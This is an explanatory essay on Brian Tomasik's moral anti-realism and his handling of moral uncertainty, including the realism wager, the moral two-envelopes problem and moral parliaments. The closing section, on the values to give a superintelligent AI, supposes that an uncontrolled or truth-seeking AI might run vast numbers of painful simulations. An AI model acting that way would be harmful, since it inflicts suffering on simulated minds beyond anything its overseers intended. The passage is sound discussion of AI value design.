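# Brian Tomasik on moral anti-realism and moral uncertainty

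## What does Tomasik mean by denying moral truth, and can anything still matter?

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering among people and animals alive today and minds that may exist in the far future. He earned a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2009, worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for four years, and in 2013 helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long run. The institute has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik*.

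Tomasik is a moral anti-realist, which means he rejects moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist can hold that torture would still be wrong if everyone alive approved of it. Tomasik thinks ethics instead expresses what people care about. He cares most about extreme suffering, which makes him a negative utilitarian. Negative utilitarianism is a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, and Tomasik does not think it is true in the realist's sense. When the host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what his moral view rested on, Tomasik named emotion, saying that he had at times suffered intensely and felt for others who do.

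On the same podcast, he said he had no strong opinion about what ordinary people mean by moral sentences. He compared such sentences to swear words, which express a feeling and stir it up in others, but granted that people also reason with them much as they do with factual statements. He was surer about his own moral statements and called himself an emotivist, someone who holds that moral statements express the speaker's feelings. He rejects moral truths by Occam's razor (prefer the simpler theory), because they would make the world more complicated and he is not sure what it would even mean for them to exist. He rejects mathematical truths on similar grounds, and treats both ethics and mathematics as fictions that people construct and then reason within. A reader who thinks 7 is prime whether or not mathematics is a fiction may suspect that he applies the razor too broadly.

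In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik puts the probability of moral anti-realism at 98%. This version of his table cites a 2016 paper, so it dates from that year or later. An earlier version gave 96%. His friend Pablo Stafforini copied that earlier version in *My beliefs* and added his own estimate of 20% for comparison. In *My beliefs, updated*, Stafforini dates the comparison to 2015. Tomasik describes most of his numbers as quick intuitive guesses, so the two-point rise means little.

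### Why morality feels objective

Someone who denies moral truths should explain why so many people feel sure that they exist. Tomasik offers an explanation in *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. He thinks morality began as a set of community norms that enforced fair play. These norms let a tribe overcome prisoner's dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by cheating even though everyone does better if nobody cheats. Punishment and reward explain why people follow such norms in public, but not why they feel bound by them when nobody is looking.

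Tomasik argues that feeling norms to be objective protects people when they wrongly think no one is watching. People who regard the norms as arbitrary rules will break them whenever they think they are unobserved, and occasionally they will be wrong. People who feel that the norms are simply right follow them everywhere, so they are never caught breaking them. A community full of such people would also cooperate where enforcement was impossible, but Tomasik puts less weight on this because it needs selection between whole groups. He finds such selection dubious for genes, since the right mutation would have to appear in many people at once, and more plausible for ideas, which can spread through a group like a disease.

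Upbringing also makes moral views feel like facts. Toddlers learn from other people that slavery is wrong, much as they learn from pain that sharp things hurt. The more unanimous the teaching, the more it feels like a fact. Almost everyone in modern Western countries agrees about slavery, so its wrongness seems beyond question there. Gay marriage was still debated when Tomasik wrote, but a few hundred years earlier its wrongness would have seemed just as obvious in many cultures. Learning about other customs can weaken this sense of certainty. Some people will become relativists when reminded of Aztec human sacrifice, and Tomasik guesses that more would do so in an anthropology department than in a Baptist church.

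Tomasik calls many of these ideas just-so stories until more evidence comes in. Even if they were well confirmed, they would not by themselves show that there are no moral truths, because evolution also gave people fairly accurate beliefs about real things, such as cliffs and poisonous berries. But nobody can explain why beliefs about cliffs helped our ancestors survive without mentioning cliffs, whereas Tomasik explains moral conviction without mentioning any moral fact. Combined with Occam's razor, which favors explanations that assume less, this difference gives an argument against moral truths.

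In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that genes and culture cannot explain why values have kept moving in a liberal direction across much of human history. He thinks this has happened because liberalism is objectively correct and people are gradually discovering it. Tomasik has no ready answer. He expects competition to weed out some moralities, such as that of the Shakers, who required celibacy of everyone, but he doubts that it strongly favours any particular ideology in advance. An anti-realist could look for a social cause of the trend, perhaps growing contact between groups that gain by cooperating, but that would need historical evidence, which Tomasik's essay doesn't provide.

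### Can feelings stand in a logical argument?

Tomasik's emotivism is a form of non-cognitivism, the view that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Critics have long challenged non-cognitivists to explain arguments such as "Murder is wrong; abortion is murder; therefore abortion is wrong." The conclusion follows whether or not one accepts the premises, but it is hard to see how anything could follow from an expression of disapproval. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Huemer objects more generally that moral statements are like ordinary assertions in every known respect, and nothing like "Ouch!" or a request to pass the tequila.

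Tomasik's reply is a sketch of how a brain might do it. Picture concepts as nodes in a network. Each node has a valence, a number for how good or bad the concept feels, and each link has a weight for how strongly one concept calls up the other. For a woman who opposes abortion, murder has a valence of −10 and the link from abortion to murder has a weight of 2. Multiply the two and abortion receives

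−10 × 2 = −20.

A man who does not think abortion is murder has a weight of 0 on that link, so murder's badness contributes −10 × 0 = 0 to his view of abortion. The syllogism likewise fails for anyone who rejects its second premise. Other links also affect each person's view. The woman cares somewhat about bodily autonomy, though not enough to outweigh the rest, and she respects the Catholic Church. The man cares more about autonomy and dislikes the Church, so for him its opposition counts slightly in abortion's favour.

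This may be decent psychology, since it shows how someone whose moral sentences only express feelings could still move from premises to a conclusion. But the critics were asking about validity. In a valid argument the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, so a person who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has made a mistake. A model of how feeling spreads through a brain only predicts what people will conclude, whether or not they reason well. In one of Tomasik's own examples, a meat-eater notices that his network is about to give a negative total for his behavior and adjusts the links until the total is positive. The same arithmetic produces both the syllogism and this rationalization, and it provides no way to tell which is good reasoning.

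The network's scores can also conflict with logic. If abortion is murder, it is as bad as other murders, yet the network makes it twice as bad as murder. A strong enough link to bodily autonomy could raise the woman's total above zero even if she still accepted both premises, whereas no added premise can undo a valid deduction. Tomasik counts this flexibility as a strength, since real moral thinking does weigh conflicting considerations, but the model does not address the critics' objection. He also admits that he is unclear on how the model should work, and that if the links ran equally in both directions, a new score for abortion would shift the score for autonomy too.

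Tomasik gives a better argument in a footnote. Voldemort killed Harry Potter's father, and James Potter is Harry Potter's father, so Voldemort killed James Potter. This inference is valid even though none of these people existed, which shows that valid reasoning doesn't require premises that are true of the real world. Strictly, an emotivist can't use this example, because sentences about Harry Potter are the kind that could be true, and emotivists deny that "murder is wrong" is that kind of sentence. The example fits Tomasik's other description of ethics, as a fiction within which people reason, which explains moral inference better than emotivism does.

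Peter Hurford, another anti-realist, took a more direct approach in *Moral realism vs. anti-realism*, a thread that the user Ubuntu started on the utilitarian forum Felicifia. Following the philosopher Stephen Finlay, Hurford read "ought" as a claim about what is likely to serve some end. "You ought to give to animal charities" becomes "giving to animal charities is likely to reduce suffering most", a factual claim to which ordinary logic applies. The choice of end remains a matter of personal preference. Tomasik replied that he agreed with basically everything in the post. On this analysis, anti-realists can use logic to argue about what people ought to do only as long as they share an end.

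### The reply to nihilism

If a person's values come from genes, upbringing and even, as Tomasik notes, blood sugar, it can seem that none of them deserve loyalty. He suspects that people cling to moral realism partly because they fear this conclusion. He describes someone who feels that a moral claim could not be otherwise, then imagines growing up differently and believing the opposite. Because she still thinks of that other person as herself, the claim no longer looks inevitable. She loses the moral feeling, and what had seemed a noble impulse starts to look like just another selfish desire.

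Tomasik calls this an avoidable failure mode, because learning where a value came from does not oblige anyone to drop it. People who read about the brain circuits behind the taste of chocolate still like chocolate, even though a differently wired brain would have liked elephant dung. He adds that there is no neutral self, free of the accidents of birth and upbringing, that could choose values properly, because without genes and experiences there would be nobody to choose. So he keeps the "magic" feeling of morality and says openly that he does so by choice.

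Tomasik's reply works against the inference from "I could have valued something else" to "I must stop valuing this". A nihilist who draws that inference assumes, without saying so, that only values with a non-accidental origin count, and an anti-realist has no reason to accept this standard. Tomasik also argues that nihilists contradict themselves, because without standards nothing could be "pointless" either. This argument is weaker. A nihilist can drop the word and stop caring, and Tomasik concedes that a persistent one may refuse to continue the conversation.

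Anyone can use the same reply to defend their values, including vicious ones. Ubuntu argued on Felicifia that without moral truth, there is no firm basis for criticizing people who want to torture babies. Tomasik can oppose such people, help restrain them and try to change their feelings, but he accepts that he cannot tell them they have got a fact wrong. On the podcast, when the conversation turned to why anyone else should hold his moral view, he said, "The real answer is because I want you to".

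### The wager for moral realism

One argument for moral realism is prudential. It concerns what a sensible person would bet on and leaves open whether realism is true. In *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Tomasik says he does not know who invented it, but he reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a version in 1997 and that some effective altruists in Oxford defended it later.

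The wager uses expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The values come from a utility function, a numerical scale that ranks outcomes by how much a person or theory values them. (Multiplying the whole scale by a positive number changes no ranking.) Let P be the probability that moral realism is true. An action's expected value is then

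P × (value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × (value if realism is false).

Now comes a premise that Tomasik labels Nonrealist Nihilism: if realism is false, nothing matters. That turns the last value into zero and leaves

P × (value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × 0.

Tomasik gives moral realism a 2% probability. If two actions are worth 50 and 10 under realism and nothing otherwise, their expected values are 1 and 0.2. At a probability of 60%, they would be 30 and 6. The first action's expected value is five times the second's in both cases, because the probability multiplies both values equally. So as long as the probability is above zero, even a person almost certain that there are no moral truths should act as if there were.

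Tomasik at first dismissed moral realism as too confused to bet on. Anyone can construct a wager about an Omnibenevolent Square Circle that rewards prayer with unimaginable amounts of good, but that gives no one a reason to pray. He then objects to his own argument that realism, unlike the Square Circle, has serious defenders. In the survey of professional philosophers he cites, 56.4% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. Religion cannot explain this majority, since 72.8% of the respondents were atheists. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, later gathered answers from 1,785 philosophers. According to Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, support for realism in that survey had risen to 62%, with 26% for anti-realism, and was 59% among atheists.

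Such numbers do not show that realism is true, but they make it risky to dismiss the view as gibberish just because one finds it baffling, and they are hard to reconcile with a credence of 98%. They also group together quite different positions. Stafforini, for instance, thinks that pleasant states of consciousness have objective value as part of the natural world, and he argues that the usual complaint about strange, free-floating moral facts therefore does not apply to his view.

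Tomasik's better objection grants realism a real chance of being true and goes after the zero. Most anti-realists do not believe that nothing matters. They think things matter to them and to others, much as most atheists still care about behaving decently. Anyone who defers to clever realists out of modesty should, by the same modesty, give some weight to these people too. Suppose there is a probability N that nothing matters if realism is false. The expected value becomes

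P × (value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × (1 − N) × (value if realism is false but things still matter to people).

With P at 2% and N at 50%, the weights on objective and personal value are 0.02 and 0.49. If P rises to 60%, they become 0.6 and 0.2, so personal value still counts even for somebody who leans towards realism. This calculation assumes that both kinds of value fit on one scale. Tomasik notes that no definite exchange rate between moral views exists, and he fixes one for the sake of argument. A realist could restore the wager by insisting that objective value outweighs personal value a millionfold, but would have to justify that ratio.

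Jacy Reese, a social scientist who now writes as Jacy Reese Anthis, objected that Tomasik misses what realists mean when he says he wouldn't care about moral truth. Reese argued that moral realism is by definition about what a person should worry about and what does matter, so moral truth would matter whether or not Tomasik cared about it. Tomasik concedes that if "matters" means "matters objectively", then without realism nothing matters, trivially. But he thinks this definition has drifted away from what people want from morality, which is reasons for action that go beyond self-interest. Using it is like taking "I have you in my heart" to require a full-sized person inside the organ.

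Tomasik then argues that people do not care about objective morality as such. If it turned out to command everyone to eat live babies, a person raised in a world where this was common knowledge would probably regard objective morality as an evil to get rid of. He says there is a tiny but nonzero chance that the moral truth is like that, so anyone who claims to be committed to moral truth, whatever it contains, should say whether they would obey. Tomasik would not obey, and if somebody published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest and carry on doing what moved him most.

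Realists can reply that our horror at eating babies is excellent evidence that no moral truth commands it, and that asking what we would do if one did is like asking how we would count if two and two made five. This reply is reasonable, but the loyalty test still applies to anyone who is uncertain what morality requires, and the wager is addressed to those people. Tomasik allows that the wager may work for a person who cares only about moral truth. But caring only about moral truth would be another personal commitment, with the same standing as his own concern about suffering.

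In *My Answers to the Big Questions*, a list he last updated in March 2026, Anthis (2021) has come to endorse the essay and puts moral anti-realism at 97%. He adds that even if there were a moral reality, he is not sure why he would care about it. He says his confidence is so high because he sees the matter as closer to logic than to empirical fact, so only a mistake in reasoning could make him wrong. This also gives some support to Tomasik's 98%, but philosophers do make such mistakes, and a clear majority of them think the anti-realists have made one.

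### What a realist can still say

Huemer (2013), in *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, turns the wager into an argument for realism. He argues that because realism might be true, and people broadly agree on some of the things they ought to do if it is, they have a reason to do those things. This reason, he says, is itself an objective moral reason, so at least one exists and realism is true. Tomasik would reject the step from possibility to reason. He would put down the book of moral truth and go on as before, so he does not grant that the mere possibility of such a book gives him a reason to do anything.

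The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce, whose writings helped interest Tomasik in reducing suffering, has an objection that is harder to dismiss because it starts from what Tomasik cares about most. Pearce said on the podcast that agony is bad by its nature. He argued that its victims do not find it an open question whether it is bad, and that an onlooker who says "not bad for me" merely lacks access to their experience. Pearce asked whether wanting to reduce suffering was really no different from supporting Manchester United. Tomasik answered that the two are metaphysically the same, though they feel very different.

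Tomasik had two replies to the claim about agony. The first is that badness that exists only in a victim's experience still depends on a mind, while realists usually mean something that does not. The second is that we can imagine a creature with one system that registers pain and another that drives it to seek more. Evolution would never favour such a creature, but nothing rules it out. Pearce agreed that it was possible, but he can still say that the creature's pain is bad, however eagerly the creature seeks it.

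Pearce still needs a step from "this is bad for the one who feels it" to "others have reason to stop it, whatever they care about". A contributor to *Debate: Morality is Objective* tries to supply it by starting with a single person. If I have a reason to prevent my own suffering that does not depend on what I care about, then suffering itself seems to be bad, which comes close to establishing moral reasons. To block this argument, Tomasik has to deny that I have such a reason. Imagine a man who knows that he will be in agony next Tuesday, could prevent it by lifting a finger, and doesn't mind. Most people would say that he is making a mistake. Tomasik may dearly want to spare him the agony, but on his view the man is not making a mistake if he has his facts straight and really does not care.

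## How can someone who denies moral truth be morally uncertain?

A moral realist who is unsure how much flies matter can say that there is a truth about this and she doesn't know it. Tomasik thinks there is no such truth, yet he has doubts of the same kind. In his summary of his beliefs and values, he weights an animal's suffering by its number of neurons raised to the power 2/5. This makes a human's suffering about 240 times as bad as a fruit fly's when each suffers equally intensely by its own standards. But his intuitions about the exponent change a lot, and he sometimes uses 1/2, 2/3 or even 1. With an exponent of 1, the human's suffering would be roughly 900,000 times as bad.

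Tomasik says that the probability an anti-realist gives a moral view is the chance that they would adopt it after learning and thinking more. If he gives 50% to the view that elephants count equally with humans, he means there is a 50% chance he would end up caring about both equally.

This definition helps with a problem that *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) raises for anyone who thinks moral judgements are feelings or desires. A person can be almost certain that something is a minor wrong, or only half sure that something else is a terrible one. A desire has just one strength, which cannot represent both how sure she is and how serious she thinks the wrong would be. Tomasik has two quantities, the chance that he would come to hold a view and how strongly he would then care.

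But MacAskill and colleagues also object to a definition much like Tomasik's, from the philosopher James Lenman. They argue that what an improved version of me would approve of is a question about psychology, and that I could know the answer and still wonder whether my improved self was right. Tomasik can reply that without moral truths there is nothing for an improved self to be right about. That seems fair, but he still has to choose which future self to listen to now, since there are many ways to improve a person and they may lead to different values.

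Moral uncertainty also differs from value pluralism, which means caring about several things at once. Someone might care about how much is going on in an animal's brain and also about the animal as a single creature, whatever its size. She need not be morally uncertain if she knows how much of one she would trade for the other.

### Two elephants and a human

Tomasik argues that it is a mistake to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and take an average. In his main example, two elephants and one human are about to suffer a temporary pain, and you can press only one of two buttons. One spares the human and the other spares both elephants. Suppose that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. (Tomasik took this figure from an old and mistaken count, but keeps it for the sake of the example.) You give 50% probability to the view that every individual counts equally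 and 50% to the view that individuals count in proportion to their neurons.

Let helping the human be worth 1. If everyone counts equally, helping the elephants is worth 2. If neurons are what count, it is worth 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The average is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 5/4.

This is more than 1, so you should help the elephants. Now let helping the two elephants be worth 1 instead. If everyone counts equally, helping the human is worth 1/2, and if neurons are what count, it is worth 2. The average is

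0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2 = 5/4.

So you should help the human. Only the unit has changed, not your beliefs or the two views. This is the moral two-envelopes problem, named after a puzzle about two envelopes of money, one holding twice as much as the other. Whichever one you pick, the other seems to be worth 5/4 as much on average, so you seem to have a reason to keep swapping forever.

The effect can be enormous. Suppose Tomasik were split evenly between his exponents of 2/5 and 1, so that a human counted for either 240 flies or 900,000. If he averaged those two numbers, a human would be worth about 450,000 flies. If he instead averaged the value of a fly, 1/240 or 1/900,000 of a human, he would get about 1/480, so a human would be worth only about 480 flies.

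Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, faced the same problem in 2018 when it considered how to divide money between people and farm animals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is worth more than one that helps 1,000 people. Measured in chickens, a person is worth either 100 of them or an astronomical number, so on average the grant that helps people is worth far more.

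### Why factual uncertainty is different

Tomasik thinks that averages work perfectly well when the only uncertainty is about facts. Suppose you have settled what you care about, and it is the number of neurons firing per second in certain pleasure centres of the brain. You can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. The human scores 1. Nobody has studied elephants closely enough, so the pair has a 50% chance of scoring 1/2 and a 50% chance of scoring 2. The expected values are

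human: 1
two elephants: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25.

Creating the elephants is the better choice, and this time the argument does not reverse. The human will still turn out to be worth either half or double the elephants, but switching to the human gains only 0.5 when the elephants score low and loses 1 when they score high, an average loss of 0.25. The ratios did not show this difference because they used the elephants' score as the unit, and that score is what you are unsure about.

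With moral uncertainty there are two utility functions. Call them f1, which goes by neurons, and f2, which counts individuals equally. Under f1 the human scores 1 and the two elephants 1/2. Under f2 the human scores 1 and the elephants 2. The average is again 1.25 for the elephants and 1 for the human. But multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of its rankings, so somebody who follows 1,000 × f1 will always act exactly like somebody who follows f1. Put the larger version into the sum:

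human: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500.5
two elephants: 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 2 = 251.

Now the human wins. A large enough multiplier on either function makes that function win, and nothing in either function determines the correct multiplier.

Tomasik defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about a fact, namely what he would come to value. This definition doesn't remove the problem, because if he learned that he would adopt f1, he would know how to rank the elephants and the human but still not know how large a unit of f1 is compared with a unit of f2.

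Pluralists can run into the same trouble. Suppose an animal's value is a number for its brain, usually between 10 and 500, plus a fixed amount w for being an individual. If w is settled, there is no paradox. If w might be either 1 or 10^100, the larger value dominates the average and brain size hardly matters. But if we divide everything by w, so that being an individual is always worth 1, the brain's number is multiplied by either 1 or 10^−100. The case where w is 1 then dominates the average, and brain size matters a great deal.

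### Scoring each view from 0 to 1

Economists face this difficulty when they compare how much different people gain. If Ann prefers tea and Bob prefers coffee, their choices show what each wants, but not who would be more disappointed to get the other drink. Tomasik argues that comparing two moral views is the same problem, so he tries one of the standard remedies, the zero-one rule, which gives the worst possible outcome a score of 0 and the best a score of 1 on every view.

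In the elephant case, the worst outcome is that all three are hurt and the best is that none are. If everyone counts equally, helping the elephants takes us 2/3 of the way from worst to best, and helping the human takes us 1/3. If we weight them by neuron count instead, these numbers swap. Each button therefore scores 1/2 on average, so they tie under the rule.

Tomasik rejects the rule because of its results in other cases. Someone might be unsure whether only her own welfare matters or the welfare of every animal on Earth does. She can raise her own welfare by a hundredth of its full range much more easily than she can do the same for all animals, so following the rule would probably lead her to act selfishly. The range is also unclear, because her best possible life might be the best one her present brain allows, or it might include rewiring that brain to be far larger and permanently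 delighted.

MacAskill and colleagues reject a similar rule for a different reason. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Setting the two theories' worst outcomes equal makes the lie as bad on the first theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the second, so Sophie must tell the truth.

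MacAskill and colleagues instead propose variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores so that all theories have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This reduces the influence of theories that put almost every option at either extreme, like the ban on lying. In the elephant case it also produces a tie, because the two views are mirror images of each other, but if their probabilities were 60% and 40%, it would favor the more likely view. So a consistent method for acting under moral uncertainty exists. Tomasik can still say that giving each view equal influence is a choice about fairness and doesn't show how the views really compare. MacAskill and colleagues largely agree, since they recommend the method only for theories that have no common scale.

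### The moral parliament

Tomasik prefers bargaining between his moral views to averaging them. He thinks of his mind as a moral parliament, in which each view holds seats, or a share of his resources, and negotiates over what to do. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) credits the parliamentary idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. If Tomasik is torn between counting a chicken as 2/3 of a human and counting it as 1/10, one faction uses 2/3 and the other uses 1/10, rather than both using the average of 0.38. Each faction puts its share of his time and money towards the projects it likes best, unless they can agree on something better.

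Tomasik gives 90% of the seats in his moral parliament to negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering. The other 10% go to a mixture of things agents care about, such as happiness, love, knowledge and paperclips. These shares cover only his altruistic values. He admits that, judging by his choices, a significant part of the whole parliament is selfish. He also divides his view of what kind of suffering matters, giving 70% to felt experience and 30% to frustrated preferences.

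Tomasik says he uses the parliament for different and incompatible values that he holds, which sounds more like pluralism than uncertainty. The 90% he gives negative utilitarianism is not the probability that it is true, since he thinks no moral view is true in that sense. The model can represent either pluralism or uncertainty, but reflection should affect them differently. Good arguments could reasonably change the other 10% if it stands for views he might come to adopt, but if it stands for things he already cares about, there may be nothing for him to find out.

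Avoiding averages is important for these values because the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose Jim has a happy life until he gets cancer at 23 and dies after months of pain. A traditional utilitarian scores his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A negative utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness ten to one, and could score them at +10 and −100. Someone who gives each view 50% weight would then score Jim's life at −40.5. But the negative utilitarian could equally well use +0.1 and −1, which have the same ratio, and the average would be +4.05.

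Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the idea a precise form using the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. First they need a disagreement point, which is what each side can expect if no bargain is reached. For two equally likely views, the best option is then the one with the highest value of

(gain on view 1)^0.5 × (gain on view 2)^0.5,

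where each gain is measured from the disagreement point. With unequal probabilities, those probabilities replace the two exponents. Multiply the first utility function by 1,000 and every option's score rises by the same factor, about 32, so the ranking stays as it was. This is exactly what the averages could not manage.

Suppose you would toss a coin to choose between the elephants and the human if the factions reached no agreement. Any change in the odds helps one faction and hurts the other, so they won't agree to change them, and you still toss the coin. This result is the same in every unit.

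### Problems with bargaining against yourself

In *Wheeling and dealing*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2022) defends a version in which each view receives resources in proportion to one's confidence in it. He likes that this limits the influence of fanatical views. A religion with a one-in-a-million chance of being true gets a millionth of the budget, however much it promises. Factions representing different views can also make deals. If one wants to save lives and another thinks the planet is overpopulated, they may both prefer to fund poverty relief, because otherwise their spending would cancel out.

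Plant also describes several difficulties, and the worst one for Tomasik concerns learning. A philanthropist is 40% confident that AI safety is the top priority and 60% confident that it is poverty, and she expects that studying more philosophy would leave her at 50% on each. The AI safety faction would gain money if she studied and the poverty faction would lose it, so they disagree about whether she should. The numbers are slightly odd, because someone who expects to end up at 50% should already be there, but the problem remains with better numbers. Each faction is certain of its own view, so neither sees any value in finding out whether it is right. Tomasik defines moral uncertainty by what he would think after learning more, but no member of his parliament wants to learn. Plant suggests adding some undecided members, which seems sensible, but someone would have to specify how they vote.

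The outcome can also depend on how many decisions the factions discuss at once. If the philanthropist is a student choosing a career and planning her donations, separate bargains might split each decision 60 to 40. A single bargain over both might have her specialise in one cause and give most of her money to the other. Because nobody is really bargaining, there is no fact about what would happen if the talks broke down, so someone has to choose a disagreement point. A coin toss is one natural choice.

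Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have come to view the bargaining approach slightly more favourably. In an early abstract, they tentatively judged it worse than maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means picking the option with the best average score across moral theories. In the 2024 version, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than averaging with a rule like variance voting.

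### Is the unit really arbitrary?

All of this assumes that moral views have no common unit, but MacAskill and colleagues think they often do. Compare a utilitarian who counts only humans with one who counts all sentient creatures and gives each animal half the weight of a person. A world of 100 people and 800 animals is worth 100 to the first and 500 to the second. It seems obvious that they agree about the value of the people and disagree about the value of the animals. But if that world is the best one possible, the zero-one rule gives it the same score on both views, which makes a person worth only a fifth as much to the second utilitarian as to the first.

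They also argue that a moral view consists of more than its rankings. Suppose Thomas used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational, and he now thinks the two are equal. He may have decided that rationality adds nothing, so humans matter less than he thought, or that animals are rational too, so they matter more than he thought. He would rank everything the same way in both cases, but he would think much more is at stake in the second.

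This is especially awkward for Tomasik. If ethics expresses what people care about, how strongly they care looks like a promising common unit for comparing moral views. Thomas can probably tell whether he now cares less about humans or more about animals. The method works best for views that share a part, or that one person has held at different times. It helps less with comparing the views of two future selves, or utilitarianism with a ban on lying. It would also give more influence to whichever view made Tomasik feel most intensely, which he might reasonably not want.

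Another reply is that much apparent moral uncertainty is factual. The Moral Weights Project, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has estimated how much the welfare of several farmed species counts relative to that of humans. It combines many theories about how evidence such as brain size and behaviour relates to an animal's capacity for pleasure and pain. The defence of combining them is that they disagree about how much a chicken can feel, not about what matters. The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, and always gives humans a weight of 1. That leaves one utility function and an unknown fact, which is the harmless case in Tomasik's own analysis.

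The defence succeeds if there is a fact about how much a chicken suffers compared with a human. Tomasik doubts that there is. He thinks that happiness and suffering are not quantities we could measure in the physical world, and that the numbers we assign them express how much we care about an experience. This fits his view of consciousness, since he gives a 69% probability to type-A physicalism, on which there are no facts about consciousness beyond the physical facts. If that is right, two people could know everything about a chicken's brain and still disagree about how much it suffers without either being mistaken. The project's defenders accept that such a view would undermine its foundations. The defence also doesn't cover doubts about hedonism itself, which many philosophers reject.

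A related 2024 proposal gives a reason for choosing the human as the unit. We know how bad pain is by feeling it. Learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion would not make a headache better or worse. So we should hold the value of our own experience fixed and ask how much of the same thing other animals have. In the elephant case, this favours the first calculation, so you would help the elephants.

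Critics respond with a thought experiment about aliens. Suppose humans and an alien species are each unsure whether the other's experiences matter half as much as their own or twice as much. If each species uses its own experience as the unit, each will put the other first. Worse, someone who had lost all memory of pleasure and pain would have no reason to favour either side, so an offer of one penny could persuade her to help the human instead of the alien. Once she had felt what being human was like, whatever that was like, she would pay two pennies to switch back to the alien. She would end up a penny poorer, and she could have predicted this. Defenders reply that humans and aliens have different evidence, and that no real person begins without any experience. This makes human experience a reasonable unit for us to start from, but it doesn't show that it is the right unit for everybody.

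The proposal covers only doubt about how far other creatures share an experience whose value we already know. It does not settle how bad a pain is compared with a frustrated wish, even within one human life. If the wish is equally likely to matter half as much as the pain or twice as much, each has an expected value of 1.25 when measured in units of the other, as with the elephants and the human. For such doubts, the proposal falls back on methods such as a moral parliament.

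### Back to the wager

Tomasik's argument about units also applies to his reply to the wager for moral realism. In the example with a 2% chance of realism, objective value had a weight of 0.02 and personal value a weight of 0.49. Multiplying the realist's scale by 1,000 changes the weights to 20 and 0.49, while multiplying the personal scale by 1,000 changes them to 0.02 and 490. By his own argument, neither version is more correct than the other, so he cannot use the original weights to show that personal value should count for more.

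They don't have to, because the realist making the wager also needs an exchange rate once things can matter without moral truth. The wager could do without one only because it assigned zero value to the anti-realist side, and zero is the same in any unit.

The parliament gives a clearer answer than the weights did. Seats go to things Tomasik cares about, and moral truth is not one of them, so a 2% chance of realism does not earn it 2% of the seats. A person who cares deeply about moral truth would give it many more seats, even if she thought realism unlikely. Her moral-truth faction has nothing to lose if realism is false, so it should act as if realism were true, which is also the wager's conclusion. Her other factions can use their own shares as they like.

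## Whose values should an AI be given if there are no moral truths to find?

Tomasik thinks belief in moral truth rarely does practical harm and may even make people behave better. He makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some people hope that such an AI would understand moral truth better than we do, and that the future will therefore go well if its designers program it to care about moral truth. Tomasik calls this assumption quixotic and thinks relying on it could be dangerous, because he believes there is no moral truth for the AI to find.

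In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) admits that he once thought much as these optimists do. At sixteen, he misunderstood how morality works and so believed that he only had to build a powerful self-improving AI and set it running. He did not acknowledge that there was a problem until he was twenty.

A programmer who tells a machine to follow the moral truth also has to specify what would count as finding it. If there is no such truth, the AI will either act on whatever passes her test or keep searching. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik worries that an uncontrolled AI might run astronomical numbers of painful simulations to settle some scientific question. A search for moral truth could also lead an AI to run such simulations.

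A realist can reply that this is an argument against careless instructions. Designers could tell the AI to look for moral truths and fall back on human wishes if it finds none. The realist can add that an AI that merely copies our values may preserve our mistakes, as one built in 1700 might have preserved slavery. These replies are reasonable, but someone still has to decide which human wishes the AI should fall back on, and Tomasik faces the same problem.

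### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected further. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands Fred box A has followed his request without giving him what he wants.

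Yudkowsky treats some moral errors in the same way. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred would not want to kill Steve on reflection.

A CEV-based AI would work this out for everyone alive, including how people would influence one another as they learned. It would act where their wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely. Some other system could also replace CEV if people's extrapolated wishes favored it.

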